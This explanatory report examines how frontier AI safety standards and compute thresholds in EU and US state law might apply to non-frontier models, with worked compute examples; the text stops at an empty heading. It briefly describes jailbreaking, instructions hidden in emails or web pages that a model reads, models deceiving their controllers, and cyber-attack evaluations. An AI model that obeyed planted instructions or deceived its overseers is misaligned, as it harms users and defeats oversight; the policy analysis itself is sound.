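# Applying parts of frontier AI safety standards to current, non-frontier AI systems

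## What frontier safety standards are and why parts of them might apply to other systems

Frontier AI safety standards are rules for how developers test, release and monitor frontier models, which are those at or near the limit of current AI capability. The standards apply to these models because such models could pose severe risks to public safety. Most AI in daily use falls outside that group and consists of older, smaller or more specialised models and the products that companies build on them. Some of the practices designed for frontier models may be worth applying to these systems too.

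Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) made that suggestion in *Frontier AI Regulation*, which proposed an initial set of standards for frontier models. The 24 authors came from universities, think tanks and AI companies, including OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Microsoft. They defined a frontier model as a highly capable foundation model that could have capabilities dangerous enough to threaten public safety. A foundation model is trained on broad data and can be adapted to many tasks. For example, one firm might turn a language model into a legal drafting aid, and another might turn the same model into a medical note-taker. A dangerous capability is one that could contribute to severe harm, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon or deceiving the people meant to control the model.

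The word "could" in the definition is deliberate, since many of the proposed practices apply before anyone knows whether a model has such an ability. The definition also excludes narrow models, even dangerous ones such as a system built to search for toxic molecules, because their builders know what they are making and more targeted laws can cover such models.

### The four core standards

The proposal begins with risk assessment. During and immediately after training, the developer assesses which dangerous capabilities the model has or might have, and how controllable it is, meaning how reliably it does what its user or developer intends. Much of the evidence comes from capability evaluations, which test whether a model has a given ability. For example, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) gives models 70 narrow cybersecurity tasks with five attempts at each and records the average success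 rate. Controllability tests check whether a model makes up facts, produces toxic text or complies with harmful requests. Anderljung and colleagues add that a capability counts as dangerous only if access to the model significantly increases the risk compared with what people could do without it. Researchers now call this difference marginal risk.

Outside experts then examine the model. Some audit the developer's assessment, and others are red-teamers, who attack a system to find its weaknesses. They need skill, time, money and roughly the access a real user would have. A shallow audit can do harm by creating false assurance.

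The results determine whether and how the developer releases the model. The paper sketches a four-level scheme, from no extra restrictions to no release, with safeguards such as customer identity checks in between. Monitoring continues after release because users discover abilities that the developer missed. Anderljung and colleagues suggest repeating a light version of the risk assessment about every three months and before any large update. If the risk turns out higher than first thought, the developer tightens the safeguards or withdraws the model.

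In a survey of 51 experts that the paper cites, 98% agreed that laboratories working towards artificial general intelligence should assess risks before deployment, and the same share backed third-party audits and close monitoring. The questions concerned only those laboratories, so the figures don't measure support for similar duties on a company with a small customer-service model.

A practice becomes a safety standard once it has a trigger, a condition that determines which systems it applies to. For example, a standard might require a developer to limit access to vetted customers if its model can find and exploit unknown software flaws unaided. Companies write rules of this form into their safety frameworks, the policies that state which risks they test for and how they will respond. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts 12 companies that published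 or updated such a framework in 2025.

A trigger can be a test result, as in that example, or something easier to measure that tends to go with capability. The usual measure is training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, counted in floating-point operations (FLOP). Anderljung and colleagues suggested a threshold of 10^26 FLOP, which they estimated would cost around $100 million or more in computing alone, and several laws now contain thresholds of this kind. A developer can calculate its training compute in advance, but algorithms improve each year, so the same number of operations produces a more capable model.

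Under this structure, a system below the frontier that never meets the trigger has no obligations, even if some would make sense for it. Anyone extending a frontier standard to such systems therefore has to choose a new trigger and decide how much of the obligation to keep.

### The claim about current systems

Anderljung and colleagues introduce the four standards in section 4 and write that these "would also likely be appropriate for current AI systems". In section 4.5 they make the weaker claim that only "parts of" the standards suit current systems. They do not explain the change or list the parts, although they remark elsewhere that audits and red-teaming could help with AI models overall.

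Their reason for the broader version is that standards specific to frontier models were still immature. In 2023 the four practices fitted both groups largely because they were so general. Almost any product, for example, benefits from some risk assessment before release. They expected frontier standards, as these became more precise, to grow more intensive and diverge from what suits other systems. They had already reserved a few practices for frontier models, such as avoiding large jumps in capability between one model and the next.

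The narrower wording is therefore safer to build on, because the broader claim depends on an immaturity that its authors thought was temporary and that has partly passed. Bengio and colleagues describe risk management in early 2026 as more structured than a year before, thanks to new company frameworks and government initiatives. They also find little standardisation and only limited evidence that the practices reduce risk in the real world. A company that adopts a frontier practice today gets a more detailed version than the one from 2023, but it is still unproven.

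Anderljung and colleagues also did not want the whole regime applied to other systems. They considered government licences justified only for the highest-risk activities and warned that requiring them for the systems of the time could create burdens out of proportion to the risk. In an appendix, they go further and suggest exempting all models trained with less than about 10^26 FLOP from frontier regulation, to spare small and academic developers. This is compatible with the claim about current systems, because models exempt from binding frontier law could still be subject to good practice by other routes. The exemption might also have an exception. Someone could take a freely released model from just below a threshold and train it past that threshold, so Anderljung and colleagues raise the idea of minimal requirements for releasing models trained with ten or a hundred times less compute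 than the threshold.

The meaning of "current" has changed since 2023. The authors judged then that no broadly capable model yet had sufficiently dangerous capabilities. They used "frontier models" to mean chiefly the next generation, and "current AI systems" included even the best models then available. Two years later, several companies released models with additional safeguards because, as Bengio and colleagues report, testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. Frontier models are now in everyday use, so the claim has to be about systems that are in use but not at the frontier ("non-frontier systems").

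Which systems count as frontier keeps changing. *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026) defines the frontier by capability, without fixed thresholds, and treats its boundary as moving with technical progress and with the tools and permissions that a model receives. Sexton (2026), in *What Are Frontier AI Models?*, counted seven frontier models in May 2026, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7. The following month, the Chinese company Z.ai released GLM-5.2, which anyone can download. It scored within a point of Opus 4.7 on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a standard benchmark, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. A model can drop out of the frontier group simply because better ones appear. Some of today's non-frontier systems are far more capable than anything in use when the 2023 paper came out.

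### Whether the frontier problems also affect weaker models

Anderljung and colleagues argue that three problems make regulating frontier models fundamentally different from regulating most other AI: the unexpected capabilities problem, the deployment safety problem and the proliferation problem. But to the extent that a weaker model has one of these problems, there is a reason to apply the corresponding standard to it.

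Unexpected capabilities arise because training does not improve every skill at the same pace. A model's average performance tends to rise smoothly with more compute and data, but particular abilities can appear suddenly, as researchers have seen with modular arithmetic, unscrambling words and answering questions in Farsi. Critics attribute these jumps to all-or-nothing scoring, which can make gradual improvement look sudden. Anderljung and colleagues reply that all-or-nothing outcomes are often what matter, such as whether a self-driving car crashes. Unexpected capabilities also emerge after release, when users write better prompts, connect the model to tools or fine-tune it (train it further on specialised data).

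The surprises during training are less of a worry for a weaker model, because if a stronger model of similar design lacks a dangerous capability, the weaker one probably lacks it too. The 2023 paper considers using such comparisons to decide which models to regulate, but cautions that a more efficient algorithm or a better dataset can make them unreliable.

Non-frontier systems can also behave unexpectedly after release. Bengio and colleagues cite a study in which researchers fine-tuned language models to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or giving unsafe medical advice, yet their benchmark scores stayed close to those of more reliable models. The effect did not require a frontier model. It is evidence of unexpected behaviour rather than a hidden ability to cause mass harm, so it is a stronger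 reason to monitor and retest ordinary systems than to run weapons-related tests on all of them.

The deployment safety problem is that developers cannot reliably stop people from misusing a model once it is available. Developers train models to refuse harmful requests, but users find wordings that get around the refusals, which is called jailbreaking. Attackers can also hide instructions in an email or web page that the model will read. Whether a use is harmful often depends on circumstances the developer never sees. For example, a model that writes persuasive copy can be used for an office newsletter or a propaganda campaign.

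None of these difficulties is specific to frontier models, and a model somewhat behind the frontier may have weaker protection. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) found GLM-5.2 similar in overall capability to OpenAI's GPT-5.2, which was released about half a year earlier. GLM-5.2's safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than those of the US models it was compared with, and they allowed it to help develop cyber exploits. However, it seemed potentially more resistant to jailbreaking and hijacking than other Chinese models of its type. These findings cover only one model, which is close behind the frontier, so they can't be generalized to the many smaller systems.

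Less capable models typically cause different harms from frontier models. Sexton lists discrimination, scams, deepfakes and intimate images made without consent, and cites the US Take It Down Act, which makes distributing such images a federal crime, as a good response. The law punishes the person responsible and puts no technically impractical restrictions on the tool. If Sexton is right, some misuse of weaker models calls for ordinary law enforcement, and testing the models for dangerous capabilities would add little.

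Proliferation, the rapid spread of a model's capabilities, occurs because advanced models are very expensive to train but cheap to run, so many more people can misuse a model than could build one. Capabilities can spread through open-weight models, such as DeepSeek's R1 or Meta's Llama 4, whose trained parameters anyone can download, run and modify. They can also spread through distillation, in which a developer trains a smaller model on a larger one's outputs so that it gains much of the larger model's ability. In March 2023, Stanford researchers made a model called Alpaca by fine-tuning Meta's LLaMA on sample answers from an OpenAI model for less than $600, though Anderljung and colleagues note that Alpaca did not fully match the OpenAI model. Capabilities can spread through leaks too. Within a week of Meta announcing LLaMA in February 2023, users had posted its parameters online, in breach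 of Meta's terms.

Weaker models spread even more easily, because they cost less to copy and run. The research group Epoch AI estimates that a single gaming graphics card costing under $2,500 can run models that match the best models of 6 to 12 months earlier. The real lag may be somewhat longer, since developers of small models are more likely to tune them to particular benchmarks. The lag is shorter without that hardware limit. On Epoch AI's measure of general capability, the best open-weight models have trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January 2026. AISI found a lag of four to five months on its narrow cyber tasks, down from 6 to 10 months in 2025. The lag was about seven months on its simulated attacks against whole networks, according to The Decoder's *Open-weight models now match frontier cyber performance from just four months ago*, but AISI considers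 this weaker evidence because it comes from fewer scenarios.

Some of these open models are too large for most people to run on their own hardware. Kimi K3, one of the largest, takes up about 1.5 terabytes and needs at least eight high-end data-centre chips, according to Tom's Hardware. Many users can still use such models through hosting services. In August 2026, eight of the ten most heavily used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace that routes developers' requests to hundreds of models, were open-weight.

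Bengio and colleagues observe that the benefits of openly releasing a model too weak to be dangerous may outweigh the added risk. But with a lag of only a few months, a developer cannot assume that a model is harmless just because it is behind the frontier. Open release also removes one of the remedies in the 2023 proposal, since nobody can recall parameters that other people have downloaded. The risk assessment for an open-weight model therefore has to come before release, whether or not the model counts as frontier.

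## Deciding which systems count as frontier

Adapting a frontier standard to a weaker system requires knowing where the frontier ends. Anderljung and colleagues accepted that a binding rule would need a more exact definition than theirs. Legislators have since written exact definitions, but these differ enough that the same model can be an ordinary product in one jurisdiction and closely regulated in another.

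### What a legal definition needs

In an appendix, Anderljung and colleagues take a list of requirements for regulatory definitions from legal scholarship. A definition should include all cases that need regulation and leave out those that don't. It should also make clear which cases it covers, be understandable to non-experts, be easy to apply and remain suitable as technology advances. For frontier AI, they add that developers should be able to tell before training whether the rules apply, since some rules may concern training. This favours definitions based on what goes into a model (data, algorithms, compute) over those based on what the finished model can do.

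California has written a similar list into law. According to the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), the state's Department of Technology must recommend each year, starting by January 1, 2027, whether to update the definition of a frontier model. It must aim for definitions that developers can apply early and simply, and that outsiders can verify. Outside verification, which the 2023 list doesn't mention, matters because a developer near the threshold has a reason to report a number just below it.

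A definition of frontier AI that tracks danger closely has to use test results, which exist only after training, while one that a developer can check in advance tracks danger only roughly. Anderljung and colleagues found none of their options fully satisfying. They expected any definition to include some harmless models, so they suggested exempting smaller ones. They also disagreed among themselves, with some preferring to define frontier development as work that aims at new and broad capabilities, such as any training run that uses more compute than was used to train the systems already deployed. A regulator could then identify a frontier project without first judging how dangerous its result might be.

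### Training compute

A compute threshold is clear, and developers can usually tell before a large training run whether they will cross it, because they plan the run's compute carefully. Compute is also expensive, so a developer that crosses a high threshold can probably afford to comply.

As algorithms improve, however, increasingly capable models fall below a fixed threshold. Anderljung and colleagues suggest lowering the threshold by formula as new models do better on standard benchmarks, much as US law adjusts some sums of money for inflation. The EU and the US states instead leave revisions to officials and legislators.

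A fixed threshold also covers more models every year as computing gets cheaper and budgets grow. Epoch AI projects about 30 models above 10^26 FLOP by 2027 and over 200 by 2030. So a threshold that nobody updates will cover many models that are no longer among the best and miss some that are more capable than the models it originally covered. Legislators should raise the threshold if they want to follow the leading companies, and lower it if they want to catch every model capable of severe harm.

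### Position relative to the best models

Another approach is to compare models with each other. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of large AI developers, counts a general-purpose model as frontier if it outperforms all models that have been in wide use for at least 12 months. *Frontier AI Auditing*, a 2026 paper on third-party audits of leading AI companies, similarly sets the cutoff at one year behind the state of the art.

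Both rules keep up with progress without amendment, and both cover more models than one might expect. GLM-5.2 was about half a year behind a comparable US model, yet it counted as a frontier model under either rule when it came out. Under the Forum's rule, it would stop counting as one about six months later, when the US model had been in use for a year. Since the best open-weight models trail by only a few months, a one-year window includes many models that their own developers might describe as behind the frontier.

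These rules are harder to apply in advance. A developer can forecast its own model's scores but not the scores its competitors will have reached by the release date. Whether a model counts as frontier also depends on which benchmarks are used, since a model can be a year behind in general knowledge but close to the best in coding.

Under a relative rule, requirements also stop applying to a model once more capable ones appear, even though the older model can still do everything it could before. That makes sense if society's defences have improved in the meantime, which Anderljung and colleagues consider a good reason for the category to change. It makes less sense if the only change is that another company has released a more capable model.

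### Measured dangerous capability

The most direct approach is to regulate models that tests show to be dangerous. The US executive order of June 2, 2026 uses measured capability in this way, with a classified benchmark for cyber ability. Keeping the test secret makes it harder for developers to tune their models to it and avoids showing attackers what to look for. But a developer then can't run the test itself to find out whether its model is covered, and outsiders can't check the result, so the approach does badly on two of California's three criteria.

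Someone also has to decide which capabilities belong on the list. Anderljung and colleagues consider letting an expert regulator keep and revise the list, but they warn of "regulatory creep", in which the list grows until it burdens models that pose little risk. A legislature could limit this by naming the factors the regulator must weigh, such as the likely scale and probability of the harm the model would add. Anderljung and colleagues expect such estimates to be very difficult and contentious.

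A regulator could also exempt models expected to perform worse than one already known to be safe. The regulated group would shrink as evidence comes in, which would appeal to anyone worried about burdening weaker systems. But the regulator would need details of data and algorithms to make the comparison, and these are often commercially sensitive and hard to interpret.

The US state laws use compute and capability at different stages. Compute determines which developers have duties, and large developers must then set capability thresholds for their own frontier models and say what they will do when a model reaches one. This works for models above the compute threshold, but the capability requirements don't cover a dangerous model below it.

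### The size of the developer

A 2025 paper from the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a US think tank, argues for regulating the company instead of the model. Under this approach, called entity-based regulation, the rules apply to developers that meet a company-level test, such as spending a certain amount on AI research and development. Spending is easier to establish than the exact compute behind one model, and a company knows well in advance whether it is near the threshold. The rules can also cover practices that aren't specific to one model, such as security and how the company uses its models internally.

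Under an entity-based rule, whether a non-frontier system is covered depends on who makes it. A small model from a very large developer could be covered, while an equally capable model from a start-up would not. This is reasonable if most of the danger lies in what large developers do in private, but less so if small companies can cheaply copy dangerous abilities from larger models.

### The thresholds in EU law

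The EU has two training-compute thresholds. Above the lower one, a model is probably a general-purpose AI model, whose provider must document it, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of the training data. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) set this threshold at 10^23 FLOP for models that can generate language, or generate images or video from text. The Commission chose this figure because training a one-billion-parameter model on a large amount of data typically takes about that much compute. The Commission's earlier draft proposed 10^22 FLOP, according to Bird & Bird's *Taking the EU AI Act to Practice*.

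The 10^23 FLOP threshold is only an indication. A model trained with 10^24 FLOP that only transcribes speech is not general-purpose, but a model below the threshold is general-purpose if it can competently do a wide range of tasks. The tier is still broad. As of July 2025, Epoch AI had identified at least 201 models above the threshold and another 126 that might be, according to The Stack's *Not sure if you've developed a general purpose AI model or not*. The EU is also enforcing the tier's rules. On August 29, 2026, the Commission's AI Office sent formal requests to more than 30 companies that had not published their training-data summaries, according to Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers*.

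The upper threshold is 10^25 FLOP. The Act presumes that a general-purpose model above this threshold has "high-impact capabilities", meaning capabilities that match or exceed those of the most advanced models, and therefore poses systemic risk. The provider must notify the Commission within two weeks of reaching the threshold or learning that it will. It then has to evaluate the model, reduce systemic risks, report serious incidents and protect the model against theft.

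A provider can contest this presumption when it notifies the Commission, using evidence such as benchmark results. It can't argue that its safeguards make the model safe, because the Commission considers that a model still poses the risks its safeguards are meant to reduce. The duties apply while the Commission considers the case. Under the Commission's approach, the level that counts as "most advanced" rises as the leading models improve, so a model just above 10^25 FLOP should become easier to exempt over time.

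The Commission can also designate a model below 10^25 FLOP as a systemic-risk model if its capabilities or impact are equivalent to those of the most advanced models. The provider may ask for a reassessment after six months if it gives new reasons. Designation is the only one of these routes that can bring an unusually capable small model into the EU's stricter tier without a new law, but the Commission has to notice the model first.

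Many people consider the upper threshold out of date. *EU countries will soon be informed on updating ‘systemic’ AI model threshold* (Bertuzzi, MLex, 2025) reported that France and Germany wanted to raise it to ease the burden on their companies. The Commission can change the threshold by a delegated act, a form of secondary legislation. *EU Commission sets 2026 priorities for AI Act secondary legislation* (LexisNexis, 2026) listed a review of the threshold among the Commission's priorities for the year. *AI model providers' outdated regulatory threshold a looming test* (Bertuzzi, 2026) reported that by April the Commission had not committed to an update, although tens of models were about to pass the threshold.

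The threshold still appears to be 10^25 FLOP in late 2026. The EU amended the AI Act in July, mainly to give companies more time to comply with the rules on high-risk AI systems. Mondaq's *EU AI Act Amendments Enter Into Force* notes that the amendments did not suspend or defer the duties on general-purpose models. The Commission has been able to fine providers of these models since August 2, according to Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026). The Commission's guidelines also seem unchanged. Mondaq's *EU AI Act News* (2026) dates them July 18, 2026, but this is probably a mistake, because the Commission issued the originals on July 18, 2025.

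### The thresholds in US state law

California, New York and Illinois all set the threshold at 10^26 FLOP, the figure Anderljung and colleagues had suggested. California's law took effect in January 2026, and New York's takes effect in January 2027. These two laws have nearly identical definitions, and both count the compute used in the original training run and in any later fine-tuning or reinforcement learning (training in which the model gets rewards for good outputs). A developer can therefore cross the threshold after the main training run.

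All three states reserve the heavier duties for developers with annual revenue above $500 million. In California and New York, any frontier developer must publish basic information about a new frontier model and report critical safety incidents. Large frontier developers, meaning those above the revenue threshold, must also publish a safety framework and summarise their assessments of catastrophic risk. These laws combine a compute threshold with an entity-based one. A start-up that spends $100 million of investors' money on a training run but has little revenue would have only the lighter duties.

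Companies that only use, host or build applications on other companies' models are not frontier developers, as DWT's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026) explains. It is less clear whether a company that fine-tunes a frontier model counts as one. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* defines a frontier developer as a person who has used, or intends to use, enough compute to meet the threshold, which suggests that someone who adds a little training to another company's model doesn't qualify. But the total also includes compute used for later modifications of "a preceding foundation model". *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026), by the law firm Cooley, advises companies that fine-tune or retrain frontier models to check whether the law covers them.

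California's legislators narrowed their 2025 bill before passing it. They raised the revenue threshold from $100 million to $500 million and excluded foundation models below the compute threshold, according to a bill analysis by the California Assembly. They wrote in the final text that they wanted to avoid "burdening smaller companies behind the frontier". They also acknowledged that models from such companies, or models behind the frontier, may pose significant catastrophic risk in the future, and that new legislation may then be needed.

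### Two example models

Two hypothetical models illustrate these definitions. Model A is a general chat model with 8 billion parameters, trained on 15 trillion tokens (words or parts of words). Model B has 30 billion parameters, and its developer made it by distillation, training it on 3 trillion tokens of text written by a frontier model, the "teacher".

The European Commission gives a formula for estimating the training compute of standard language models:

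C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token, about two to make a prediction and about four to work out how to correct it. Repeated data counts each time, so training on 61 billion tokens 164 times counts as about 10 trillion tokens. The formula suits dense models, which use all their parameters for every token.

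For the two models, this gives:

- Model A: 6 × (8 × 10^9) × (15 × 10^12) = 7.2 × 10^23 FLOP
- Model B: 6 × (30 × 10^9) × (3 × 10^12) = 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP

Both models are above the EU's lower threshold, generate text and can do a wide range of tasks, so both are general-purpose AI models. Model A's training compute is about 1/14 of the EU's upper threshold and about 1/140 of the US states' threshold. Its developer could badly misjudge the compute and the model would still be below both. The Commission asks only for an estimate accurate to within 30%.

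Model B is harder to place because generating its training text with the teacher also took compute. For the 10^23 test, the Commission counts only the compute that directly updates the model's parameters, which leaves Model B at 5.4 × 10^23 FLOP. For the 10^25 test, it counts all the compute that contributed to the model's capabilities. This includes the compute used to generate synthetic data that is not publicly accessible, even samples the developer discarded, but not the compute used to train the teacher.

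If the teacher is a very large model that uses a trillion parameters for each token, generating 3 trillion tokens takes 2 × 10^12 × (3 × 10^12) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP, because writing text requires only the two prediction operations per parameter. Adding Model B's own training brings the total to about 6.5 × 10^24 FLOP, which is still under the threshold. But developers often generate more text than they need and keep the best of it. If Model B's developer kept only half, the teacher must have generated 6 trillion tokens. The total would then be about 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP, and the EU would presume that Model B poses systemic risk. With this teacher, Model B exceeds the threshold if its developer discards more than about 37% of the text.

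The result depends on how many parameters the teacher uses, which the developer may not know if the teacher belongs to another company. With a teacher one-fifth as large, Model B stays well below 10^25 FLOP even if the developer discards half the text. The Commission also leaves out publicly accessible synthetic data, since developers may be unable to tell it from other public text. Two identical models could therefore fall into different tiers if only one developer published its training set. A developer whose model exceeds the threshold can still argue that a 30-billion-parameter model doesn't match the most advanced ones.

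The California and New York definitions mention training and later modifications but not generating data. Even if the compute the teacher model used to generate data counted, a total of 1.25 × 10^25 FLOP would be an eighth of the threshold.

New York's original law covered models distilled from a frontier model if the compute cost was above $5 million, according to a client alert on JD Supra. Model B's own training would take about 300,000 chip-hours, based on the Commission's assumptions about the speed of Nvidia's H100 chips. At an assumed price of $3 an hour, that is roughly $900,000, well below the threshold. Including the cost of generating the 6 trillion tokens from the large teacher would add about $20 million. The provision would therefore have covered Model B only if generating the training text counted as part of training it, and only if the developer had also spent more than $100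 million in total on frontier models. New York removed the distillation provision in March 2026, when it brought its definition into line with California's, Cooley reports.

| Definition | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| EU general-purpose AI model (above 10^23 FLOP) | Yes | Yes |
| EU systemic-risk model (above 10^25 FLOP) | No, unless designated | Depends on the teacher's work, or on designation |
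| California, New York and Illinois (above 10^26 FLOP) | No | No |
| No more than a year behind the best models | Probably not | Possibly |

The last row depends on test results, which Model B lacks because it is invented, but a yes is plausible. A compressed 30-billion-parameter model fits on a gaming graphics card, and Epoch AI estimates that the best models that fit on one are 6 to 12 months behind the frontier. Model B could therefore count as frontier under the one-year rule, even though its own training used about 185 times less compute than the US states' threshold. A purely entity-based rule would classify Model B only by who built it.

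### When someone modifies a model

Many non-frontier systems are modified versions of existing models. The European Commission holds that a company that modifies a model, called a downstream modifier, takes on a provider's duties only if the modification significantly changes the model's generality, capabilities or systemic risk. Its indicative threshold is that the modification uses more than a third of the compute used to train the original model.

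Suppose a company fine-tunes Model A on 1 billion tokens of medical text. The same formula gives 6 × (8 × 10^9) × 10^9 = 4.8 × 10^19 FLOP, or about 27 hours on one H100 chip. This is about 1/15,000 of the original compute. The limit is a third of the original compute, or 2.4 × 10^23 FLOP. To reach it, the company would have to train Model A on 5 trillion tokens, 5,000 times as much text.

If the modifier can't find out or estimate the original compute, the Commission sets the limit at a third of the relevant threshold instead. For an ordinary general-purpose model, that is a third of 10^23, or about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP. The medical company is still about 700 times below this limit, but the limit is about seven times lower than the one based on Model A's actual compute. Modifiers of a model like Model A can therefore use more compute before reaching the limit if the developer publishes its training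 compute.

The rule is relative because a fixed limit would be stricter for people who modify large models. Training a large model takes more compute than training a small one on the same data. SB 1047, a 2024 California bill that the governor vetoed, included a fixed limit. According to an analysis by the California Assembly, the bill would have covered a fine-tuned version of a covered model if the fine-tuning used at least 3 × 10^25 FLOP.

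The Commission acknowledges that few modifications now come near a third of the original model's compute, but it expects more to reach that threshold as modifiers use more compute. Modifiers who reach it with an ordinary general-purpose model have to document only their own changes and the data they used. If the original is a systemic-risk model, the EU presumes that the modified version is one too, and the modifier takes on the full set of duties.

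*European Commission publishes guidelines on obligations for general-purpose AI models* (Technology's Legal Edge, 2025) argues that compute is a poor guide to how much a model has changed. It reports first-hand observations of institutions fine-tuning open-weight models and quickly making a material difference to their capabilities, with fairly small datasets and far less than a third of the original compute. It gives no measurements, but the objection is sound in principle, because what a model learns depends on the content of the data as well as the amount. For example, training a model on a billion tokens of medical notes takes as much compute as training it on a billion tokens of working cyberattacks.

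The Commission would presumably answer that the one-third figure is only indicative and that the change must be significant. The status of a modifier who is far below the limit but has changed the model a great deal is therefore uncertain. Ordinarily, the medical company does not become the provider of a general-purpose model. It may still be the provider of an AI system, the finished product in which the model runs, and then it has whatever duties the Act attaches to that kind of product.

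## How systems below the threshold acquire dangerous capabilities

A model's capability depends on more than training compute. Developers can also make a model more capable by using compute more efficiently, copying abilities from a stronger model, or training it further on one task. After release, users can give it more time to work or connect it to other software. Any of these can give a model below a compute threshold an ability that once required a model above it.

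### More efficient training

Training efficiency has improved greatly since 2023. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI trained the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, with 2.1 × 10^25 FLOP, about twice the threshold above which the EU presumes systemic risk. GPT-4 scores 126 on Epoch AI's index of general capability. Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model that the Chinese company Moonshot released in January 2026, scores 148 and was trained with only 5.8 × 10^24 FLOP. That 22-point gap compares with about 8 points between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. The EU's threshold would therefore cover GPT-4 but not Kimi K2.5, which is far more capable.

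The same thing has happened at the higher US threshold. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, from July 2025, used 5 × 10^26 FLOP, five times the threshold in the three state laws. Kimi K2.5 matched Grok 4's score of 147 about half a year later with roughly 1/86 of the compute. Epoch AI marks its Grok 4 compute estimate as speculative, but even if the true figure were five times lower, Kimi K2.5 would have used only about 1/17 as much.

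### Distillation and compression

Model B, the invented 30-billion-parameter model from the previous section, took far less compute to train than its teacher because it was distilled from the teacher after the compute-intensive learning was already done.

Compression makes an existing model cheaper to run. Quantization stores each parameter with fewer bits. At the usual 16 bits, Model B's parameters take up about 60 gigabytes, which is too much for a gaming graphics card. At 4 bits they take up about 15 gigabytes, which fits, usually with some loss of quality. Pruning deletes parameters that contribute little. In *AI’s Frontier Is Moving. Its Legal Definition Should Too*, Maldonado also mentions sparse upcycling, in which a developer uses a finished model's parameters to start a larger model that uses only some of its parameters for each token. This saves training compute, but the new model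 needs more memory than the original.

Distillation matters more than compression for compute thresholds because a distilled model's training compute is counted separately from the original model's, so it can fall below the threshold. A quantized copy of a frontier model has the same training history as the original, so it presumably stays above the threshold.

New York's legislators tried to address this in June 2025 by passing the RAISE Act with a clause on distillation. The clause applied when the distillation cost more than $5 million in compute, according to the law firm Alston & Bird. The governor signed the act in December after negotiating changes with the legislature, and signed the amendment that removed the clause on March 27, 2026. The law takes effect only on January 1, 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, so the clause never applied to anyone.

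The distillation clause would probably have had a limited effect. The act's $100 million spending test would have exempted a start-up that distilled another company's model, so the clause would mainly have covered large companies' smaller models. The $5 million minimum would also have excluded small distilled models like Stanford's Alpaca, which cost far less. Still, the clause was the only provision in the three state laws that regulated a model because of its origin.

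### Fine-tuning for a narrow task

A general model is trained on thousands of subjects. A company that cares about only one can fine-tune the model on that subject and greatly improve its performance there at low cost. *Position* (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) classes this among "non-model gains", meaning improvements that don't come from a better base model. The authors work at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. They cite research in which specialised datasets improved performance as much as a 1,000-fold increase in training compute would have.

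If fine-tuning did that for Model A, the invented 8-billion-parameter chat model, the model would perform on the chosen task like one trained with 7.2 × 10^26 FLOP, about seven times the US states' threshold. It would be no better at other tasks, but a person who wants to cause harm may need only one skill. Most fine-tuning presumably achieves much less.

Dangerous skills can also be a side effect of training for something else. In August 2026, Z.ai released GLM-5.3, which uses the same base model as GLM-5.2. Z.ai attributed every gain to additional post-training, the training that follows the initial run, according to noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026). The company presented the model as a coding model with "emergent" cyber capabilities, which suggests its main aim was better coding. Finding a flaw in a program to fix it takes much the same skill as finding one to exploit.

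### More computation at the time of use

Users can often get better answers from a model by letting it reason for longer or try a problem many times. Goemans and colleagues call this improvement "inference gain", because running a trained model is called inference. In one of their examples, researchers used a version of Alibaba's Qwen3 with only 4 billion parameters. They applied a method called recursive self-aggregation, in which the model writes several solutions and combines groups of them into better ones over several rounds. On some tasks, the small model then matched the high-effort setting of o3-mini, a much larger reasoning model from OpenAI.

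Goemans and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3.2 beat Google's generally stronger Gemini 3 on several prominent benchmarks by using 1.5 to 2.5 times as many tokens. Extra tokens can make a large difference in cybersecurity. The firm Lyptus Research measured how long a task, in hours of expert work, a model can complete half the time. For OpenAI's GPT-5.3 Codex, this rose from 3.1 to 10.5 hours when the researchers allowed ten million tokens instead of two million, according to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*.

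None of this computation counts towards a training threshold. Ansari (2026), in *Beyond Training*, finds that the EU threshold and the US order of 2023 set no obligations based on the compute used to run a model. Ansari suggests that an ability that takes 10^26 FLOP of training in a model that answers once might take only 10^24 in a model that makes many attempts. These figures are illustrative, but 10^24 is close to what Model A used. Caputo (2025), in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier*, warned that laws based on the scale of initial training would miss progress from reasoning at the time of use. Caputo also thought that initial training might be reaching its limits. Initial training has kept improving since, but the warning doesn't depend on it reaching a limit.

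Extra computation can't make up for every weakness. It did little for earlier models and became effective after developers used reinforcement learning to train models to reason at length. AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* describes a test in which models attack a simulated company network in 32 steps, which would take a human expert about 20 hours. Each model could use up to 100 million tokens per run. At advertised prices, a full run cost about $85 with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek V4-Pro. A user could make about 70 attempts with V4-Pro for the price of one with Opus.

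But V4-Pro did not get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, a model seven months older that was not at the cyber frontier even when it came out. GLM-5.2 kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. AISI can't tell whether it lacked the necessary hacking skill or the ability to carry out a long plan. Cheap attempts help most when a model succeeds occasionally and can recognise success, but they don't help with a step it can never complete.

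### Tools and other software

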